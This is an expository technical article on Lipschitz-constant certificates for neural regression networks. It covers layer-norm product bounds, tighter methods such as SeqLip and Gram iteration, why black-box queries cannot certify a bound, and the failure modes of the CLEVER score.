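# Lipschitz-constant certificates for neural regression networks and why they fail to scale to large models

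## What a Lipschitz constant guarantees about a regression network

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which the function can stretch the distance between two inputs. If the constant is 3, moving the input by some distance moves the output by at most three times as much, from any starting point and in any direction. The tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to Rudolf Lipschitz, who wrote down an inequality of this kind in 1864 while studying Fourier series and later used it to determine when a differential equation has exactly one solution. Machine learning researchers now use the constant to prove limits on how far a neural network's output can move when someone alters the input slightly. They call such a proven limit a certificate.

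### Regression networks and small input changes

A neural network is a function made of layers. In the simplest design, each layer multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix, adds a fixed vector, and applies a simple nonlinear function, called the activation function, to each resulting number. ReLU, a common choice, keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Training adjusts the matrix entries, called weights, and the added vectors until the outputs fit a set of examples. A regression network returns its final numbers as the answer, such as a steering angle or the coordinates of a camera, while a classification network treats them as scores and picks the label with the highest one.

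In both classification and regression networks, a change to the input too small for a person to see can change the output greatly. Researchers call these altered inputs adversarial examples. One driving network in *UniAda* (2026) predicts a steering angle of 0.1° from a camera image, but 21° after an imperceptible change to the pixels. Because regression networks predict numbers instead of class labels, *UniAda* defines an attack as a search for the change that maximizes the difference between the two predictions.

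The user decides how large a gap matters, so *RS-Reg* (Rekavandi, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2024) describes the attacker's goal as an output beyond the user's tolerance, written ε. This tolerance depends on the application and varies widely. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized α-Smoothing for Regression Models* (Rekavandi, Farokhi and colleagues, 2024) suggests 0.5 m for locating a camera in a 100 m by 100 m scene. *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (Theau and Ducoffe, 2026) sets the limit at 1,000 m for estimating an aircraft's position from pictures of the runway.

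A certificate covers every input change up to a stated size, including changes nobody has tried. By contrast, searching for bad inputs and finding none proves little. When Theau and Ducoffe altered their runway images, a standard gradient-based attack often did worse than random sampling, so a tester who relied on the attack alone would have overestimated the system's safety.

### Distances, slopes and the constant

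A norm measures the size of a change δ. The Euclidean norm, written ‖δ‖, is the square root of the sum of the squares of δ's entries. The max norm is the largest absolute value of any entry, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute values. Norms below are Euclidean unless stated otherwise.

For a function f, the Lipschitz constant L is the smallest number for which

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L ‖x − y‖

holds for every pair of inputs x and y. This is the global constant. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks*, also define a local constant, for which x and y must both lie in a chosen region, and they let the input and the output have different norms. The local constant can never exceed the global one and may be far smaller. The function x², for example, has no finite global constant, because it grows steeper without end, but between −1 and 1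 its local constant is 2.

A Lipschitz constant depends on the norms used to measure changes in input and output, so it is incomplete if quoted without them. For example, the function f(x₁, x₂) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ has constant 5 in the Euclidean norm, which is the length of the vector (3, 4). In the max norm, a perturbation of size 1 can change both inputs by 1, so the constant is 7. In the ℓ1 norm, the changes to the two inputs can total at most 1. The output then changes most when only x₂ changes, so the constant is 4.

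The Lipschitz constant can also be expressed through the Jacobian of f, the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output i changes as input j changes. The Jacobian's norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. For Euclidean length, this is the spectral norm, the matrix's largest singular value. On a convex region, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points, the Lipschitz constant equals the largest norm that the Jacobian reaches anywhere in the region. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) states this for functions with a single output. The constant cannot be larger than this norm because the change in f from x to y accumulates along the straight line between them, so it is at most the largest norm times the distance. This step needs convexity, which keeps the line inside the region where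 the limit on the norm holds. The constant cannot be smaller either, because a tiny step from the point where the norm is largest, in the direction the Jacobian stretches most, gives a ratio of output change to input change as close to that norm as one likes.

ReLU has a kink at zero, where its slope is undefined, so a ReLU network has no Jacobian at some inputs. Jordan and Dimakis proved that the network's Lipschitz constant still equals the largest Jacobian norm if one uses a generalized Jacobian at those inputs. This is the set of all weighted averages of the limits that the Jacobian approaches from nearby smooth points. ReLU itself has slope 0 below zero and slope 1 above it, and its generalized Jacobian at zero contains every value from 0 to 1, so its Lipschitz constant is 1.

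### From the constant to a certified radius

Suppose a regression network f has the constant L, and someone changes its input from x to x + δ. By the definition above,

‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ ≤ L ‖δ‖.

The right-hand side is at most the tolerance ε as long as ‖δ‖ ≤ ε/L. This makes ε/L the certified radius, meaning that no change of that size or less can move the prediction by more than ε. Once L is known, computing the radius takes one division, and a global constant gives the same radius at every input. If a local constant is guaranteed only within a distance r of x, the certified radius is the smaller of r and ε/L, because the constant may not hold further out.

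The true constant is usually unknown, but any number proven to be at least as large, called a Lipschitz bound, also gives a valid guarantee. The radius shrinks in proportion, so a bound one hundred times too large gives a radius one hundred times too small, even though the network is just as stable. Underestimating the constant is worse because the certificate may then be false. Brau and colleagues warn that this can happen with the power method, a common routine for estimating a spectral norm. It approaches the answer from below, so stopping it early makes the estimate of L too small and the radius too large.

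Suppose a network reads a colour image from a camera, with pixel values from 0 to 1, and returns a position in metres, with a tolerance of 0.5 m. Digital images usually store each colour channel of a pixel in 8 bits, which gives 256 levels, so the smallest possible alteration is one level in one channel, a change of length 1/255. The certified radius is 0.5/L, so the certificate covers this change only if L is at most 127.5 m per unit of input. With L = 10 the radius is 0.05, nearly thirteen levels in one channel. With L = 1,000 it is 0.0005, about an eighth of a level, and the certificate, though true, covers no 8-bit image other than the original. The threshold for L rises in proportion to the tolerance. Rekavandi and colleagues accept errors of 1 m or 5 m in their experiments, depending on the scene, which would raise it to 255 or 1,275 m per unit.

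Changing one channel value by one level is a very weak attack. The images in those experiments measure 480 by 854 pixels, which gives about 1.23 million channel values. Changing all of them by one level is still invisible, but the change has a Euclidean length of about 4.35, and L would have to be at most 0.115 m per unit for the certificate to cover it. In the max norm, both changes have size 1/255. For an image of this size, the max-norm constant can be up to about 1,109 times the Euclidean one, a factor equal to the square root of the number of channel values.

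The Lipschitz constant also depends on the units. If the same network takes pixel values from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, a constant of 127.5 m per unit becomes 0.5 m per grey level. The certificate is unchanged, because the radius of 1/255 becomes one grey level, which is the same change in the image. A small L therefore does not indicate a stable network unless we know the input and output units and have a tolerance to compare it with.

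A classifier's prediction holds as long as the highest score stays highest, so its certified radius depends on the margin between the network's two highest scores instead of a tolerance ε. Brau and colleagues show that in the Euclidean norm the radius is the margin divided by √2 L, where L is the Lipschitz constant of the scores. A large margin therefore guarantees little if L is also large. In one image classifier they plot, a margin of 10.2 falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. Training can enlarge a classifier's margins, but it cannot enlarge a regression tolerance of half a metre. A regression network also cannot compensate by shrinking its outputs, because they have to stay in metres.

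The certificate establishes that the network's prediction is stable. If the network places the camera 30 m from its true position, the certificate proves only that small changes to the image will leave the prediction about 30 m off. Stability is measured from the network's own prediction for a practical reason: the prediction is available when the system is in use, and the true value may not be. Zhang and Frank (2026) give this reason for their own guarantee in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*.

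When the true value is known, as in a test, the triangle inequality shows that the error after an input change δ is at most the error before it plus L‖δ‖. Theau and Ducoffe's 1,000 m limit applies to distance from the true position. On unaltered images, their system has a median error of about 201 m with the usual geometric solver, so an image with that error would leave only about 799 m for ε. One step in their system selects the runway detection with the highest confidence, and a slight change to the image can change which detection is selected. Because the output can then jump, the system has no Lipschitz constant and therefore no Lipschitz certificate.

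### The claim that only small models qualify

In principle, one number certifies a regression network at every input, but recent work on regression tends to dismiss the method briefly. Rekavandi and colleagues call Lipschitz analysis "only feasible for small-scale regression models" and say it needs full access to the model's parameters and certain types of activation function. Zhang and Frank write that such techniques typically require access to the parameters and "scale poorly to deep architectures". Both papers instead develop randomized smoothing, which averages a model's outputs over many noisy copies of the input and needs only those outputs.

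Neither paper measures the limitation, and both cite *Approximating Lipschitz continuous functions with GroupSort neural networks* (Tanielian, Sangnier and Biau, 2021) for Lipschitz analysis. It is an odd source for a claim about scale, because the weights of its networks are constrained to keep the Lipschitz constant at or below 1, so nobody has to compute a bound after training. Tanielian and colleagues study how well these networks, whose activation function sorts small groups of numbers, can approximate other functions. Their experiments are small, with at most 20 layers of width 50, and measure how closely the networks fit, not how much computation a certificate takes or how tight it is. One theorem shows that a network of size on the order of (2√d/η)^(d²) is enough to approximate any 1-Lipschitz function of d inputs to within an error η. That size grows very quickly with d, but it is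 an upper limit on the size needed to fit the hardest such function, not a measure of how hard it is to certify a trained network.

The claim may still be right on other evidence, but there is also some evidence against it. Brau and colleagues describe LipNeXt, a 2026 design that brings Lipschitz certificates to models with a billion parameters, though for classification. Whether the claim holds depends largely on what "feasible" means, because a Lipschitz certificate can fail on a large model in three different ways.

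The bound may be loose. Suppose the camera network has a true constant of 50 m per unit, which gives a radius of 0.01, or about two and a half grey levels in one channel. If the best available proof shows only that the constant is at most 5,000, the certified radius drops to a fortieth of a grey level. The network is good enough, so a better proof could make the certificate useful.

A tight bound on a network's Lipschitz constant exists, but computing it may take too long. Jordan and Dimakis can compute the constant of a ReLU network exactly in some norms, but their method's running time grows exponentially in the worst case, and they do not expect it to scale to the largest image classifiers.

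Alternatively, the true constant may be large. In the steering example, two images a distance ‖δ‖ apart produced angles 20.9° apart, so the network's global constant is at least 20.9/‖δ‖ degrees per unit. The change between those images was invisible, yet with a tolerance of 1°, a certificate from the global constant can cover changes at most about a twentieth that size, even if the constant is computed exactly. The only remedy is a different network with a smaller constant, and whether one exists that still predicts accurately depends on how sharply the correct output changes with the input.

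## Multiplying layer norms, and why the bound grows with depth

The oldest way to bound the Lipschitz constant of a trained network is to multiply the constants of its layers. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, trace this product bound to a 2014 paper by Szegedy and colleagues on adversarial examples. The bound needs only one constant per layer, so it takes little computation even for networks with millions of weights. For deep networks not trained with certification in mind, it is valid but usually too large to be useful.

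### The rules for layers and blocks

Suppose a network applies a function f and then a function g, with constants L_f and L_g. For any two inputs x and y,

‖g(f(x)) − g(f(y))‖ ≤ L_g ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L_g L_f ‖x − y‖.

The composition of the two functions therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most L_g L_f, and repeating this step layer by layer gives a bound for a network of any depth.

A dense layer turns x into Wx + b, where W is its weight matrix. Subtracting two outputs cancels b and leaves W(x − y), so the layer's constant is the spectral norm ‖W‖. An activation function that acts on each entry separately has a constant equal to its steepest slope, which is 1 for ReLU. For K dense layers with ReLUs between them, the product bound is

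L ≤ ‖W_K‖ · … · ‖W₂‖ · ‖W₁‖.

Some activation constants in the literature are larger than necessary. Scaman and Virmaux list 1 for the sigmoid, but Luo and colleagues prove that the constant is 1/4. Using 1 still gives a valid bound, but with ten sigmoid layers that bound is 4¹⁰, or about a million, times larger than the bound using 1/4.

A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights over an image and computes a weighted sum at each position. This is also a linear operation, so its Lipschitz constant is the spectral norm of the equivalent matrix. For a 32 by 32 image with 64 input and 64 output channels, that matrix is 65,536 by 65,536. If the convolution wraps around at the image's edges, a Fourier transform splits the matrix into 1,024 blocks of 64 by 64, and the layer's norm is the largest norm of any block. Most networks instead pad the edges with zeros. This gives the same outputs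 as wrapping around on a slightly larger image with a border of zeros, so the wrap-around norm at that larger size is a valid upper bound.

A max-pooling layer, which keeps the largest value in each window of the image, has constant 1 if the windows do not overlap. If one value can belong to four windows, the constant can reach 2. Batch normalization multiplies each feature by a factor that stays fixed after training, so *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (Khromov and Singh, 2023) uses the largest factor as the layer's constant.

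A residual block adds its input to the output of a branch g, giving x + g(x). If the branch has Lipschitz constant L_g, the triangle inequality bounds the block's Lipschitz constant by 1 + L_g. The block's actual constant can be much smaller. If g(x) = −x, for example, the block always outputs zero and has constant 0, but the bound is 2. Multiplying the bounds for sixteen blocks in a row gives 2¹⁶, or 65,536, if every branch has constant 1, and about 4.6 if every branch has constant 0.1.

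Scaman and Virmaux's algorithm AutoLip applies these rules automatically in one pass through the network's operations, from input to output. For each operation, it multiplies the largest possible derivative with respect to each of its inputs by the bound already found for that input, then adds the products. For a plain chain of layers, this gives the product bound.

### Computing a spectral norm without underestimating it

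The power method, also called power iteration, starts from a random vector v, multiplies it by W and then by the transpose of W, rescales it to length 1, and repeats. Each round multiplies v's component along each singular direction by the square of that direction's singular value, so v gradually aligns with the direction that has the largest value. The estimate is ‖Wv‖, which cannot exceed the spectral norm of W because v has length 1.

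The shortfall can matter. Suppose the largest singular value is 1, the other 999 are 0.9, and v starts with equal components in all 1,000 directions. After ten rounds the estimate is only 0.907. In a network with fifty such layers, the product of the estimates would be more than a hundred times too small. That product might still exceed the network's true Lipschitz constant, because the product bound is usually so loose, but there would be no proof that it does.

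Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration*, approach the norm from above instead. They start from the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squares of all the entries. This also equals the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, so it cannot be smaller than the largest one. Replacing W by WᵀW squares every singular value. After t such replacements, taking the Frobenius norm and then the 2ᵗ-th root gives

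(σ₁ᵖ + σ₂ᵖ + …)^(1/p), with p = 2ᵗ⁺¹,

where σ₁ is the largest singular value of the original matrix. No term is negative, so the result is never below σ₁, and as p grows the largest term swamps the rest. For the matrix with 1,000 singular values, the bound starts at 28.5, falls to 1.12 after four replacements, and is 1.00001 after six.

In a test by Delattre and colleagues, Gram iteration converged to the limit of numerical precision in fewer than 12 iterations, while power iteration had not converged after 2,000. But Gram iteration has to compute WᵀW in full, whereas power iteration needs only matrix-vector products. For convolutions, Delattre and colleagues therefore work on the small Fourier blocks in parallel. They also rescale the matrices at every step, because the high matrix powers would otherwise overflow, and must undo the rescaling at the end to keep the bound valid.

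Gram iteration's guarantee holds only in exact arithmetic. Processors round every result, by up to about one part in 17 million in the common 32-bit format, so a computed norm can be slightly below the true one. To preserve the guarantee, the certifier can add a proven allowance for the accumulated rounding error or use interval arithmetic, which tracks a lower and an upper limit for every number.

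The network's predictions contain rounding errors too. If the computed output is always within η of the exact one, an input change δ can move the computed output by up to L‖δ‖ + 2η. The certified radius then shrinks from ε/L to (ε − 2η)/L, a reduction of 0.4% for a tolerance ε of 0.5 m and an η of 1 mm. Proving that η is small can be harder than allowing for it, because later layers may amplify a rounding error from an early one, and the simplest bound on that amplification is again a product of layer norms.

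### A network that computes |x|

Even with exact norms, the product can be far above the true constant. Take a network with one input x, two hidden units and one output. The first layer has weights (1, −1), so it produces x and −x. ReLU turns the negative one into zero. The second layer has weights (1, 1) and adds the two results:

ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = |x|.

The slope of |x| is 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero, so the true Lipschitz constant is 1. The first layer turns a change of size 1 into the change (1, −1), which has length √2, so its norm is √2. The second layer adds its two inputs, which stretches a change most when both entries are equal. The change (1, 1)/√2 has length 1 and becomes √2, so this layer's norm is also √2. The product of the two norms is 2, twice the true constant.

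Twenty copies of this network in a row still compute the absolute value, so the Lipschitz constant is still 1, but the product of the layer norms is 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. With an output tolerance of 0.5, the true constant would certify a radius of 0.5, while the product certifies only about half a millionth. Merging the second layer of each copy with the first layer of the next, which is possible because no ReLU separates them, does not reduce the product, because each merged matrix has norm 2.

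The error arises because multiplying the norms combines two worst cases that cannot occur together. The second layer stretches a change by √2 only if the change's two entries are equal, but the first layer always produces changes with opposite entries. The product is also computed as if every ReLU were on and passed on its change in full. In this network, one of the two ReLUs is off whenever x ≠ 0, so the change that reaches the second layer has length 1 instead of √2. If both ReLUs could be on, the two entries would cancel and the output would not change.

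Shrinking one layer's weights and enlarging the other's by the same factor changes neither the function nor the product of the layer norms. Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018) gave an early account of the layer-by-layer method's theoretical and practical limits in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*. Leino (2023), in *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification*, summarizes their result as showing that the product cannot tightly bound even basic functions in ReLU networks.

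Replacing ReLU with MinMax, which sorts two numbers instead of setting negative ones to zero, removes the problem here. If both layers have weights (1, −1)/√2 and MinMax puts the larger number first, the network again computes |x|. Both layers now have norm 1, so the product is exactly 1. The original ReLU network can keep its weights if the bound considers both layers together. For example, the semidefinite program LipSDP returns exactly 1 for a single copy.

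### How far the worst directions are from lining up

In a network with many units, the same loss occurs at every activation layer. The Jacobian of a ReLU network at a given input is

W_K D_{K−1} W_{K−1} … D₁ W₁,

where each D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every ReLU that is on and a 0 for every ReLU that is off. The product bound can equal the norm of this matrix only if, at some input, each D carries the direction in which one layer's output is largest exactly onto the direction that the next layer stretches most. Because D can only keep or delete entries, it has little power to turn one direction into another.

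Scaman and Virmaux estimate how loose the product bound is for an idealized network in which the two directions are random and each layer has one singular value far above the rest. Even with the most favourable choice of active ReLUs, the directions overlap by only about 1/π, so the product is too large by a factor of about π for every activation layer. A network with five weight layers has four activation layers, which gives a total factor of π⁴, or about 97. Trained layers are not random and have several large singular values, so this factor is the most that correcting for misalignment could gain in their setting.

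Their second algorithm, SeqLip, reduces the overestimate. It uses the singular value decomposition to split each inner weight matrix into two halves, then groups the facing halves of neighbouring matrices with the activation layer between them. For each group, it finds the pattern of on and off ReLUs that gives the largest norm, and it multiplies these largest norms together. The |x| network has four patterns, with slopes of 0, 1, −1 and 0, so SeqLip returns 1. It also returns 1 for the chain of twenty.

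A layer with n ReLUs has 2ⁿ activation patterns, so Scaman and Virmaux search them all only for layers of up to about 20 units. For larger layers they use a heuristic, Greedy SeqLip, which may miss the maximum, so its result only estimates an upper bound and cannot support a certificate. They also prove that computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, even for two layers.

### Measured gaps in regression networks

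Scaman and Virmaux also trained small regression networks, with 20 units per layer, to reproduce a random smooth function of two variables. With only two inputs, a fine grid search can find the steepest slope almost exactly.

| Layers | Product bound | SeqLip | Steepest slope found by grid search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.0 | 21.5 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 134 | 72.9 | 7.1 |
| 7 | 295 | 130 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 |

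The ratio of the product bound to the steepest slope rises from 5 at four layers to more than 1,100 at ten. With an output tolerance of 0.1, the ten-layer network is stable to input changes of about 0.006, but the product bound certifies only 0.000005. The network has just a few thousand weights, so the product bound can fail on a small network if it is deep enough, and the claim that Lipschitz analysis works for small regression models does not always hold for this bound.

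Pintore and Després (2024), in *Computable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, use networks whose exact Lipschitz constants they know, so they don't need to search for them. The networks approximate x² between 0 and 1, with weights set by hand. As depth increases from one to six layers, the true constant rises from 1.5 to 1.98, while the product of the layers' max-norm constants rises from 3 to 2,049.

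They also test bounds that keep some of the cancellation between layers. One, due to Combettes and Pesquet, writes each ReLU slope as ½(1 + z), with z between −1 and 1, and multiplies out the Jacobian. Some of the resulting terms multiply neighbouring weight matrices directly, so opposite signs can cancel before any norm is taken. For |x|, the two terms contribute 0 and at most 1, so the bound equals the exact constant. On the six-layer x² network, this bound is 66, and a refinement by Pintore and Després gives exactly 1.98.

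The refined bound is not always exact. For the same function built from different weights, it grows linearly with depth, while the product of layer norms still grows exponentially. Both refinements also sum a number of terms that doubles with every layer, so they give a tighter bound but require much more computation.

### Measured gaps in larger networks

For larger networks, most measurements come from image classifiers. In 2018, Scaman and Virmaux obtained a product bound of 3.62 × 10⁷ for the 2012 image classifier AlexNet. Greedy SeqLip gave a lower figure of 5.45 × 10⁶, but this was an approximation that used only the 200 largest singular values of each layer. They could not say whether the true constant was close to either number.

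Khromov and Singh later compared the product with the steepest slope at actual data points, which is a lower bound on the true constant. For ResNet50, a residual network trained on the ImageNet photo collection, the two differed by about 40 orders of magnitude. The product was already around 10²⁷ before training. They computed the spectral norms with a power method, which can underestimate them, so the product is not a strictly proven upper bound, but no plausible underestimate would change the conclusion.

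The true constant lies in that gap, and slopes at data points can miss the steepest places. In Scaman and Virmaux's ten-layer regression network, the steepest slope at a data point was 10.0, against 17.1 on the grid. Khromov and Singh looked for steeper places by averaging pairs of the 1,000 images at which the smaller ResNet18 had the steepest slopes, and the slopes less than doubled. It seems very unlikely that such searches underestimate the constant by dozens of orders of magnitude, but they can only give a lower bound, and a certificate needs a proven upper bound.

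A network's true Lipschitz constant can also grow with depth, though more slowly than the product of its layer norms. Khromov and Singh trained fully connected classifiers with one to five hidden layers of 64 units on a small dataset. According to their fitted curves, going from two hidden layers to five multiplied the product by about 21 and the steepest observed slope by about 6.

Unlike adding layers, widening a network does not necessarily make the product bound worse, even though it adds weights. As Khromov and Singh widened convolutional networks, both the product and the observed slopes rose until the network was just large enough to fit its training data, and then fell. Gamba, Azizpour and Björkman (2023), in *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent*, found the same peak in the upper bound for convolutional and residual networks. However, the product seemed to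 rise again in Khromov and Singh's widest fully connected networks.

How a network was trained also matters. In *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025) estimated local constants within a distance of 0.15 of test images by searching for the steepest slopes. For ResNet-110, an image classifier with 110 layers, they found 235, while the product of the layer norms was 2.34 × 10¹⁰. An average excess of 18% per layer is enough to produce this 100-million-fold gap. Part of the gap may also come from comparing a local estimate with a global bound.

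Adding strong random noise to the training images cut the local estimate from the search about sixtyfold, from 235 to 3.8, while the product rose almost sixfold, to 1.32 × 10¹¹. The two measures therefore disagreed on whether the network had become more stable. For LiResNet, a residual network designed to limit its Lipschitz constant, the local estimate was 22 and the product was 37. With noise in training, the figures were as close as 7.9 and 9, so the product can be nearly tight for a deep network designed to keep it tight.

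## Why the certifier needs the weights and limits the activation functions

The product bound and the tighter bounds on trained networks are computed from the weight matrices, so the certifier needs white-box access, which includes the architecture and the weights. Rekavandi and colleagues count this requirement as a drawback of Lipschitz analysis, along with its restriction to "certain types of activation functions". They want certificates that work with black-box access, where the certifier can send inputs to a model and read its answers but cannot see its architecture, weights or gradients.

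A certifier needs the weights because any finite set of input-output pairs is consistent with networks whose Lipschitz constants are arbitrarily large. No better algorithm can remove this need. The limits on activation functions vary by method, and researchers have lifted several of them since 2019.

### What a finite set of queries leaves open

Suppose an outsider sends a million images to a network that locates a camera, and the answers vary as if its Lipschitz constant were about 10 m per unit. These answers can't prove that the constant is at most 20 m per unit, because adding a few ReLU units to the network can make the constant far larger without changing any of the million answers.

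Let t be a weighted sum of the pixel values, with weights whose squares add up to 1. Each queried image gives one value of t, so the queries mark at most a million points on a line and leave gaps between them. Choose a gap with centre c and a number w smaller than half the gap's width. The function

s(t) = (h/w) · [ReLU(t − c + w) − 2 ReLU(t − c) + ReLU(t − c − w)]

is zero up to t = c − w, rises in a straight line to the height h at t = c, falls back to zero at t = c + w and stays there. Adding this spike to one of the network's outputs changes none of the observed answers, because every queried image lies outside it. In a deeper network, one more unit per layer can carry the spike to the output, since ReLU leaves positive numbers and zero unchanged.

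The spike has slope h/w, so the new network's constant is at least h/w minus the old constant. If the queried values of t lie between 0 and 1, at least one gap is about a millionth wide. A spike with h = 30 m and w = 10⁻⁷ fits inside it and has a slope of 300 million m per unit. Narrowing the spike further increases the slope without limit. The outsider cannot tell which of these networks produced the answers, so a valid bound would have to hold for all of them, which no finite bound can do.

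Choosing each query based on earlier answers does not help, because both networks give the same answers, so the next query is also the same. Random queries have some chance of hitting a given spike, but narrowing the spike can make that chance arbitrarily small. Knowing the layer sizes does not help either if a network with three fewer units per layer could have given the same answers, because the spare units could produce a spike.

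The argument fails only if the outsider can try every input. Two sensors that each report one of 256 levels have 65,536 possible joint readings, so a computer can query them all and take the largest ratio of output change to input change. There are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, which is too many to query. *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026) likewise rules out estimating an upper bound without sampling every input, and constructs a lower confidence bound instead.

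A trained network may well contain no such spike. *Functions with average smoothness* (2020) points out that a single pair of points can make the Lipschitz constant arbitrarily high even if the function is nearly constant elsewhere, so it replaces the worst slope with an average one. An average is reasonable for studying how hard a function is to learn, but a certificate has to cover the worst input, and an attacker will look for the steep places that an average hides.

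### Sampled gradients and the CLEVER score

The spike is flat around every queried point, so it leaves the gradients there unchanged. A certifier who has the weights but uses them only to compute gradients at chosen inputs therefore cannot detect the spike either. The largest sampled gradient norm is a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, and choosing samples better can raise this bound but cannot turn it into an upper bound.

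Nazarov, Gehret and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Sample Approximations of (Local) Moduli of Continuity*, divide the input region into parts and sample more often where the gradients have been large or variable. On small untrained ReLU networks, their estimates from 50,000 sampled points were close to the exact constants, while the certified bound from LipSDP was well above them. The sampled estimates erred on the unsafe side, however, because they were too low. The method is consistent, meaning its estimate approaches the true constant as the number of samples grows. Huang, Roberts and Calliess (2023), in *On the Sample Complexity of Lipschitz Constant Estimation*, offer a faster consistent method based on least-squares regression. Without further assumptions about the function, the user cannot know from consistency alone when to stop sampling.

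Piat, Fadili and colleagues (2022), in *Towards an Evaluation of Lipschitz Constant Estimation Algorithms*, test such methods on ReLU networks whose constant they set to exactly 1. They choose the weights so that the signal each layer stretches most enters the next layer along the direction that layer stretches most, and the ReLUs leave that signal unchanged. Random search then has to find the single half-line of inputs where amplification is greatest. The quality of the lower bound from random search depended only on the number of inputs, not on the number of layers. Piat and colleagues also distinguish true bounds, which always lie on the stated side of the constant, from false bounds, which are intended to but may not.

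The best-known false bound of this kind is the CLEVER score, which Weng, Zhang and colleagues developed for image classifiers in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018). It estimates how far an image must move before the classifier assigns it to a chosen other class. The algorithm draws 500 batches of 1,024 random points within a distance of 5 from the image. At each point it computes the gradient of the difference between the two class scores, and it keeps the largest gradient norm in each batch.

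In extreme value theory, the suitably rescaled maximum of a batch can approach only three families of distributions as the batch grows, and one of these, the reverse Weibull family, has a finite upper end. Weng and colleagues fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the 500 maxima and use its upper end as an estimate of the local Lipschitz constant. The CLEVER score is the difference between the two class scores at the original image divided by this estimate, capped at 5. Because the fitted upper end can lie above every sampled gradient, CLEVER may overestimate or underestimate the constant.

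The fit was good for nearly all the images, but some scores were too high to be guarantees. Weng and colleagues compared these scores with the distances at which an attack changed the label. For Inception-v3, a large classifier of photographs, the CLEVER score exceeded the attack's Euclidean distance for 15 to 25% of images, depending on the target class. They describe these excesses as fairly small. For two other large classifiers, the score exceeded the attack's distance for at most 4% of images.

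*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) shows that CLEVER's error can be arbitrarily large. Goodfellow puts a staircase function in front of the network that rounds each pixel value to one of 255 steps. The network works almost as before and is just as easy to fool with changes of a few grey levels. But the staircase is flat almost everywhere, so every sampled gradient is zero and CLEVER treats the network as constant.

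CLEVER is meant only for functions that have a Lipschitz constant, and a staircase with jumps has none, so Goodfellow replaces the jumps with narrow ramps. For an image with 150,528 values, CLEVER's 512,000 samples contain about 77 billion values. If the ramps take up one part in 10¹³ of each step, their slope is 10¹³, and the chance that even one of these values lands on a ramp is below about 1%.

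This can happen even when nobody adds a staircase on purpose. Goodfellow notes that a sigmoid unit with a large input can be so flat that the computer rounds its gradient to zero. CLEVER gives no warning when this occurs, and Goodfellow points out that it only estimates a bound and does not prove one.

### What an outsider can establish

Queries can still prove that a claimed bound is false. Suppose a supplier states that the camera network's constant is at most 10 m per unit. If two images 0.01 apart produce positions 0.5 m apart, the constant is at least 50 m per unit, so the claim is wrong. But a blind search for such a pair works poorly in high dimensions. Weng and colleagues tried an older method by Wood and Zhang that uses only the slopes between pairs of sampled points. On a classifier of handwritten digits, it estimated an average safe distance of 9.9, while an attack succeeded at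 2.4.

If someone with the weights supplies a bound L, the outsider can compute the certified radius ε/L without further access. For the product bound, the supplier could keep the weights secret and publish only the norm of each layer. The outsider could multiply the norms but could not check them without the weights, so relying on the certificate would mean trusting the supplier or an auditor.

A trusted Lipschitz bound L also lets ordinary queries limit the output between tested points. If the output at one input is y, the output at a distance r from that input cannot exceed y + Lr. Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz study algorithms that use this kind of reasoning to find the largest value of a black-box function and certify how close they have come. They show that the number of evaluations the best possible algorithm needs depends on how much of the input region has values near the maximum.

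The number of queries needed to test a network from outside can become very large when the network has many input variables. Suppose an outsider wants to know whether the output exceeds a safety limit by ε or more anywhere in a unit cube of inputs, and L is a Lipschitz bound in the max norm. If the output exceeds the limit by that much at one point, it stays above the limit at every point closer than ε/L. Away from the edges of the unit cube, these points form a smaller cube of side 2ε/L. If that side is 0.1, a random query has a 1 in 100 chance of hitting the smaller cube when there are two input variables, but only a 1 in 10 billion chance when there are ten. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) uses this reasoning to show that a known Lipschitz bound makes such tests possible, but with a number of queries that grows exponentially with the number of input variables.

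A Lipschitz certificate for a model requires its weights. Without them, outsiders can still guarantee the stability of something other than the model itself, as Rekavandi and colleagues do with averages of its answers to noisy copies of the input. The need for weights limits who can produce the certificate, but it has little to do with the model's size. A company has the weights of its own network whether there are a thousand or a billion of them, and so does anyone who downloads a model with public weights.

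### The slopes of common activation functions

A function φ of one number is slope-restricted on the interval from α to β if

α ≤ (φ(y) − φ(x)) / (y − x) ≤ β

for every pair of different numbers x and y. The fraction is the slope of the straight line that joins two points on the graph. On a smooth curve, this always equals the curve's own slope at some point in between, so α and β can be the curve's smallest and largest slopes. The Lipschitz constant is then the larger of |α| and |β|.

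Bounds on an activation function's slope give more information than its Lipschitz constant alone. ReLU and the absolute value both have Lipschitz constant 1, but ReLU's slopes lie between 0 and 1, while the absolute value's range from −1 to 1. LipSDP obtains tighter bounds than the product of layer norms partly by using ReLU's narrower slope range.

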